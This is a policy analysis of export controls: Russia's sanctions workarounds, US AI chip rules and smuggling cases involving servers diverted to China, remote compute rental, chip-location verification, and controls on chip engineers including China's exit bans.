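By value, China replaced about five-sixths of what Russia lost from other suppliers, but part of that value came from higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold to other countries. Adjusting for these price increases makes the share that China replaced much smaller.

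| Assumed rise in Chinese prices | Supply from China at the old prices | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 83% |
| 30% | 62 | 51% |
| 87% | 43 | 19% |

The true figure for 2023 is probably between those in the first and last rows. The Bank of Finland's average runs to 2024 and covers a different set of goods, and part of the increase could reflect better models rather than higher prices for the same ones. The studies also use different data and starting periods, and "everyone else" includes countries that never joined the sanctions. Even so, the claim that Russia replaced nearly everything it lost depends heavily on measuring the goods by dollar value rather than by number of parts.

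The table covers everything in the listed categories, including chips for washing machines and bearings for lorries, so the weapons factories may have lost less than the table suggests. But wartime demand has grown, so a factory might be short of parts even if it received as many as in 2021.

The higher prices hurt Russia less than they would hurt most buyers. At the 2023 rate, it would spend about $10.5 billion a year on battlefield goods. If all of these goods had become 87% more expensive, the increase would account for about $4.9 billion of that, or roughly 4% of Russia's planned 2024 defence spending.

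Threats to banks reduced the trade faster than export licences did. In December 2023 the United States said it would penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Unlike Chinese customs officers, Chinese banks that needed dollars had a reason to comply. By Sher's figures, China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December to about $300 million in March 2024. Some of the December total may have come from a rush to finish deals, and traders reportedly moved to smaller banks with little American business to lose.

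The EU has also considered restricting whole countries instead of single companies. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed banning sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to countries with a high risk of resale to Russia. It would have been the first use of a power the EU created in 2023. Such a ban removes the need to prove where each machine went, but it also cuts off honest buyers in those countries and pushes them towards Chinese suppliers.

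Russia gets labour as well as weapons from North Korea. According to MSMT, North Koreans now build military drones at factories in Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan. In early 2025, Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean workers. The two countries share a land border and have almost finished their first road bridge across it, so the workers can reach Russia without passing through any other country's border controls.

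## Have export controls kept AI chips out of China?

Nearly all the most powerful AI chips on the open market are designed by two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, and made by one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Few supplier states have ever had this much control over a product. Russia, by contrast, can buy ordinary chips from many sellers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have had fewer of them as a result. But smugglers have probably brought in at least tens of thousands, and Chinese companies have rented others in Southeast Asia. Since December 2025, the US government has also approved sales of several hundred thousand more.

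Most of China's AI companies work openly, but the controls still matter for covert programs because a secret military project would draw on the same supply of chips.

### The rules in December 2026

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more to China or to other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies still use, scores about 16,000. Some weaker chips also need a licence.

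An exporter also needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company anywhere else in the world. In June 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

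On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the risk of diversion as the reason. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals that involve only certain approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

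Some chips that require a licence can still be approved for export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The plan also gave the US government a 25% fee.

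By May 2026 the department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, according to figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

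Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

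#### How the rules got here

Companies legally exploited gaps in earlier versions of the controls. The first version, in October 2022, limited chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400.

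In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, but did not replace it until November 2026. Until then, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could keep buying the best chips without a licence, as long as they had no Chinese parent company.

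### From a false buyer to China

Court papers in several recent cases describe much the same route. A broker or front company orders servers, which typically hold eight AI chips each, and names a customer in a country where the export needs no licence. The maker ships the servers there, and a freight company sends them on to China. A. Q. Khan's buyers used similar methods to get centrifuge parts.

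On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he faces three counts for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors say he and others gave manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

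One order, priced at about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a packing list that showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's associates allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also name the Chinese government as a buyer, which makes the case more relevant to covert programs than most. No court has ruled on the charges.

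The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Super Micro manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. The indictment does not charge or name Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 for customers in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

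A Commerce Department officer went to inspect the servers in December 2025. Prosecutors say the servers were already in China by then, and that Sun had helped fill a warehouse with thousands of dummies carrying the real servers' serial numbers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, in October 2026, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

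Sun has pleaded guilty, but the case against the others is unresolved. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip.

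### How many chips reached China?

The price in the Lui case gives a rough way to turn dollars into chips, if each server held eight:

$7.6 million ÷ 27 servers ≈ $281,000 per server

$281,000 ÷ 8 chips ≈ $35,000 per chip

At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips and $2.5 billion about 71,000. The second figure is probably too high because the Super Micro case includes newer and more expensive chips, and prosecutors have not shown that every server reached China. Even so, these two cases alone could account for tens of thousands of chips.

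Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that was detected. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist tried to estimate the whole trade in a 2025 report for CNAS. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on scattered evidence such as press reports and sellers' claims.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If those chips cost $50,000 each, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, a rate of 80,000 a year, which is well within the range for 2024.

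The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power when the chips differ. An H20, for example, does only about 15% as many calculations a second as an H100. The table therefore converts each source of supply into the number of H100s that would do as many calculations a second.

| Supply to China | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales, 2024 | about 1 million | about 150,000 |
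| Smuggled chips, 2024, low estimate | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | up to 200,000 | up to 150,000 |
| Chips the US approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | at least 879,000 |

The H20 figure is a forecast analysts made in mid-2024. The figures for smuggled chips assume that every chip was as fast as an H100. The Huawei figure comes from congressional testimony in June 2025 by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It assumes that Huawei's best chip is about three-quarters as fast as an H100. Other analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many chips.

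If the median estimate is right, smugglers supplied almost as much raw computing speed in 2024 as a million legal chips did. This comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the H20, which moves data in and out of memory quickly and so runs finished models well. The smuggled chips were far more useful for training new models.

The last row is by far the largest. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything the department approved, China would have received more than six times the median estimate of a year's smuggling. A change in licensing policy can therefore affect China's supply of chips more than either smuggling or customs enforcement does.

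### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company can use an American chip without importing it by renting time on it in another country's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the ten largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of these chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese developers had less reason to take that risk when they could rent the same chips, apparently lawfully.

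The Commerce Department had previously advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It now says its October 2023 rule already barred exports of chips meant to serve Chinese companies remotely. Lawyers doubt this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

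A company that rents chips abroad still has to get its data to them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. Once they had trained a model, they could take it home in a much smaller file.

Carrying drives makes sense when there is a lot of data. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 93 days to send:

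8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

The engineers could travel under their own names because neither the trip nor the drives needed an American licence. A border officer who searched their luggage would have found ordinary computer equipment. Unless a government restricts the data itself, border officers can record such a trip but have no grounds to stop it.

#### What the new threshold allows

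The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the combined computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100-class chips, together they had 2,400, more than three times the limit. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

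A patient developer can still do a good deal with 750 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 750 of them, that would take

2,788,000 hours ÷ 750 = 3,717 hours ≈ 155 days

The developer would need more time for experiments and failed attempts, and leading models now take far more computing than V3 did. The limit therefore does little to stop someone from repeating work from two years ago, but it is a serious obstacle to training today's best models.

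Splitting work between sites won't always get around the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and workloads. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites and use them to run models or try small experiments. A single large training run is harder to divide this way because its chips must constantly exchange results.

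The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be a larger gap. These systems choose videos and products for users of social media and online shops, and they run on the same chips as language models. A data centre in Johor that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese video company would have to find out whether the company also uses them for language models. The company has little reason to tell it, and the operator may lose its largest customer if it asks too many questions.

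### Who checks?

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small staff for the amount of trade it oversees. Its 2024 budget was about $191 million, to cover everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly cost 13 times that amount. The bureau carries out roughly 1,500 checks abroad a year, and in 2025 it reportedly had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

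An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. Suppose that a buyer has secretly sent on 5% of the chips in a data centre. If the inspector picks 60 at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspection works only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake one. In the Super Micro case, nearly everything on display was allegedly fake, but an officer who compared labels with a list would have found the right serial numbers. Running a calculation on a few servers would have been a better test. Surprise inspections also help, because setting up thousands of dummies takes time.

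Cases can also stall after someone reports suspected smuggling. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer that the Commerce Department suspected of smuggling chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026.

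Private companies do much of the remaining checking. American law forbids freight forwarders to move goods when they know the shipment will break export rules, and they must keep records for five years. They can check names against blacklists and notice when a small firm suddenly orders millions of dollars of servers. But a forwarder in Kuala Lumpur who handles the second half of the journey may never see the American paperwork, and if he is part of the scheme, he will not report it.

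Chip sellers now have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and whether any of those customers have Chinese owners. If a data centre refuses to answer, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buyers can lie in their answers, as they can on end-user certificates, but the questions may still catch careless buyers, and a lie gives prosecutors evidence to use later.

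### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

Congress may soon require a way to check where chips are without sending an inspector. One method relies on the speed of light. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so the chip is at most

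300 km × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

away. (The division by two allows for the journey there and back.) The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, in which light is a third slower.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may just be busy. Governments would need trusted computers close to most large data centres, and someone would have to visit any chips whose replies were slow or missing.

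The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed such a test because they had labels but not the chips' keys. But if someone extracts a key, a machine in Johor can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The test also can't find chips smuggled before it existed that never connect to the internet. And a chip that is in Johor passes even if a Chinese company is renting it.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies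 that rent out its chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for American audits.

The bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes two companion measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

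The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require the timing test. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of verifying location, and periodic inspections would have been enough. Rehman objects that regular inspections give a buyer time to hide evidence, and says they should be random or at very short notice. The alleged staging of dummy servers supports her point.

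### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Chinese developers have complained about a lack of computing power for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek said its new V3.2 model knew less about the world than the best American models because it had received less training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

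DeepSeek's explanation is technical and plausible. A developer that is behind has a good reason to blame the chips, but these companies also had reasons to look strong to investors and their own government. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest a shortage, although some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected the department to cut the number.

The shortage has pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800's slower chip-to-chip links and published its methods, so competitors everywhere could copy them. Such improvements shorten the delay that a given shortage causes, but chips still matter, because a developer with ten times as many can use the same methods to train a bigger model.

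A more serious objection is that the controls are building up China's own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He was not neutral, because his company was losing sales. But a Chinese data centre that could buy any Nvidia chip would have little reason to put up with Huawei's less reliable software, and each customer that switches to Huawei gives it money and experience.

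China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, however, and the controls also make it harder to build one. Huawei's factories cannot buy the best Western chipmaking machines, which is presumably why a secret laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly tried to build one. Part of China's apparent success at home also came from diversion, because for some time Huawei did not make its own AI chips. CSIS estimated that TSMC had produced more than two million of the chips' main components for companies that were secretly buying on Huawei's behalf.

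The Chinese government has also kept some American chips out. Its customs officers reportedly told shipping agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, just as the United States began to allow their export. Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power now so that its companies will buy Chinese chips. If so, lifting the American controls would bring in fewer chips than the licence applications suggest.

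Commercial developers probably bear most of any remaining shortage. If the Chinese government wanted 10,000 H100s for a secret project, it would need only 7% of the chips smuggled in 2024, going by the median estimate. It could also take them from a company that had bought them legally, and the company would have little choice but to comply.

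## Can controls on AI and chip engineers hold knowledge in place?

A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips can try to make its own, but very few people know how to build the machines it would need. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine with help from former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the originals. Governments had kept ASML's best machines out of China but had not stopped the company's former staff from going there. Several governments now have rules for AI and chip engineers, and China's are the strictest. Such rules can delay a project that depends on a few specialists. They can do much less to delay a Chinese AI project, because most of the people it would need already live in China.

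### The Shenzhen project

The most advanced chipmaking machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells them, for about $250 million each. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the Shenzhen laboratory finished its prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

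One Chinese engineer who had worked at ASML received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues, who were also using false names. Many recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, so they had less to lose professionally. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. China also reportedly gave passports to some recruits who had become citizens of other countries, although Chinese law does not allow dual nationality.

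The account of the laboratory relies on unnamed sources, mainly two people who knew the project. The Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not comment. Reuters also found recruitment offers, patent filings and auction listings that are consistent with this account, but these cannot confirm that the prototype exists. Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* takes the main facts from Reuters, so it does not independently confirm them.

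If the account is right, controls on machines had already been quite effective. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and three people told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's chip industry for years. Without a complete machine to copy, the laboratory salvaged parts from older ASML equipment and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through middlemen who hid the real buyer. The prototype fills most of a factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

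The parts of the prototype that work are roughly the parts the recruits knew. In an ASML machine, a laser hits drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, now has a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on them in 18 months. The prototype's main weakness is its mirrors. Zeiss needs months to make its mirrors, and its staff hold much of the skill, so hiring from ASML would not have brought that skill to China.

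The laboratory is also trying to create tacit knowledge of its own. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. They need parts to practise on, so tighter control of used equipment would slow their training as well as the building of machines.

#### How far behind is it?

Forecasts of when China will have a usable EUV machine differ by up to 15 years.

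| Basis of the forecast | What would happen | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government's goal | The prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Experts quoted in the South Korean press | China has a viable machine | Not before 2036 |
| ASML's own pace | Chips go on sale | 2043 |

The last row assumes that China needs as long as ASML, which took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. China will probably be faster, because it knows that the method works and employs people who have used it. If the prototype makes chips in 2030, China will have done in five years most of what took ASML 18. Nobody can say how much of the difference would be due to the recruits and how much to money and hindsight.

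The third row comes from Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that its output is 15 watts. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, so a 15-watt source could process seven or eight if speed rises in proportion to power. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

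China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser circuits. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun producing an advanced version by July 2026. But the leading Chinese model reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells such optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this from the Financial Times, which also relied on unnamed sources. If the report is true, the lenses probably came from used machines or through a middleman. China apparently still has trouble replacing the optics, even for this older technology.

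### Which engineers can a supplier state hold back?

A retired ASML engineer does not break export rules just by flying from Amsterdam to Shenzhen. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work, and European privacy law limits its ability to track them. Their contracts forbid them to reveal secrets, but those terms are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

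The United States can do more because its law applies to its citizens abroad. When the Commerce Department first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it also barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone in the United States. Support includes delivering or servicing equipment, even if none of it is American. The rule applies to factories that make processors of about 16 nanometres or less, or memory above certain limits, such as flash memory with 128 or more layers.

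The effects appeared within days. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory. Yangtze Memory reportedly asked its own American employees in important technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These people risked losing a passport or green card, and possibly going to prison.

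Chinese companies and their staff then adjusted. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. Yangtze Memory kept advancing, and by early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights had found chips from the company with more than 200 layers. Losing its American staff may have delayed Yangtze Memory, but did not keep it below the level at which the rule applies.

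The rule also does not cover anyone who is not a US person. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, relied heavily on Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked for TSMC and Samsung before joining in 2017. A Dutch engineer without an American passport or green card could take a job that his American colleague had to refuse. In 2023 the Commerce Department narrowed the rule further by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or friendly countries, so it now mainly affects those who work for Chinese companies.

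#### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Under a law amended in 2022, Taiwan requires people who do government-funded work on core technologies to get approval before they visit China. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the job. Those who go without approval face a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $65,000 to $325,000. The list of core technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres or below. But engineers may not need approval if their company funds the research, and companies fund most of the research in Taiwan's chip industry.

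Chinese companies can also recruit without asking anyone to travel. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal poaching. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to open a Taiwanese office that looked like an ordinary foreign business. An engineer could join that office and pass on what he knew without leaving Taiwan. Payroll and company records are more likely to reveal such a scheme than passport checks are.

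South Korea relies mostly on contracts and criminal law. Companies with officially protected technologies can sign agreements with their leading experts that bar them from joining a foreign competitor, and can ask the government for an expert's travel records if they suspect a leak. Courts have imprisoned former Samsung employees for passing memory technology to Chinese firms. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. They said one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left. A luggage search could have caught such notes only if the officer recognized what they were.

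The Netherlands has focused on who gets access to the knowledge. Its defence ministry told Reuters that the country was developing rules requiring "knowledge institutions" to screen staff for bad intentions or vulnerability to pressure. A draft law published in 2025 would cover about 8,000 students and researchers a year. It would apply regardless of nationality, which avoids the discrimination that led Dutch courts to strike down the earlier rule on Iranians. But the draft covers universities and research institutes, and the Shenzhen recruits learned their skills at a company. Many had also worked there for many years before they left, so screening them when they were hired would probably have found nothing.

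### China's exit controls

China can stop its own citizens at the airport. Since 2025 it has extended travel limits that once applied mainly to officials, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies to people in private AI firms. Only two of these measures appear in published regulations, and the rest were reported by journalists citing unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
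| March 2025 | Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Passports of some DeepSeek staff held | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval before foreign travel for selected AI staff at private firms | Unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad in connection with investments | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking export control or technology trade rules | Published regulation |
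| Late September 2026 | Approval before foreign travel for some executives' spouses and children | Unnamed sources |

The 2025 advice was not a ban. Officials worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was keeping some employees' passports. An employer who holds an employee's passport can stop a trip without a government order, and no border record will show that the trip was planned.

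The requirement to get approval for foreign travel followed in May 2026. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says it covers some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose people for their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. Some AI engineers already had to report their foreign trips but did not always need permission. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the requirement covers.

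#### What the published rules allow

The July regulation closes a gap that Chinese investors had used. A company that could not export a controlled technology might open a foreign subsidiary and send engineers to explain it there. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says some investors had regarded this as a legal grey area. Article 13 now forbids investors to transfer banned technology by moving technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training overseas, and they need a licence to transfer restricted technology. The regulation also covers individual residents of China, so it may apply to a foreign startup founder who lives there.

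Much of this concern came from the case of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, although the company had already moved, barred two of its co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times.

The September regulation deals with people who have already broken a rule. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a citizen from leaving if he has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no time limit for these bans, whereas bans for other offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, last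 six months to three years. The authorities must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but they can skip this if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of the ban only when a border officer turns him back.

Some of the restrictions journalists have reported go beyond what the regulation authorises. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that it creates no general approval system and that nobody may be kept in China solely because of their job or employer. According to Bloomberg's sources, however, officials picked people for the approval list because of their work. The list may have another legal basis, since an older law lets central departments stop people from leaving if their departure could harm national security. Or it may depend mainly on pressure, because a founder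 who needs government contracts and licences will probably comply without asking which article applies.

Requiring approval for families departs even further from the published text. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. At the time of the report, officials had notified several people and planned to add more. The report gives no reason for the requirement, but a likely one is that executives are more apt to return from a conference abroad if their children are still in China.

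#### Beijing's reasons and the price

Beijing says the September rules protect sovereignty, security and development. China's internet regulator has said that they target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The consultancy Trivium took the rules as a sign of how serious China is about keeping technical knowledge at home. China has reason to worry about American companies, since Meta has offered AI researchers bonuses of $100 million, which few Chinese employers could match.

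The restrictions may also drive people away. An ambitious young engineer now has a reason to go abroad before he becomes important enough for the list. Researchers who already work abroad may hesitate to return, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 leading researchers leave China each year and 50 return. An approval rule cuts the departures to 10 but puts off 25 of those who would have returned:

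before the rule: 50 − 30 = a gain of 20 researchers

after the rule: 25 − 10 = a gain of 15 researchers

The rule has stopped two-thirds of departures but still left China with fewer researchers than it would otherwise have had. This loss may take years to become clear, because the government can count the people it stops from leaving but not those who decide to stay in California. Beijing may accept the loss if its main aim is to protect a few secrets.

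Collaboration suffers too, because a researcher who has to wait for approval may miss the conference where he would have heard about new methods, and a foreign laboratory may stop inviting people who might not come. The published rules have also frightened people whom they probably don't affect. A Beijing resident said he felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail report. Taiwan warned its people to take extra care in China, which regards them as its own citizens. A Taiwanese official said the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

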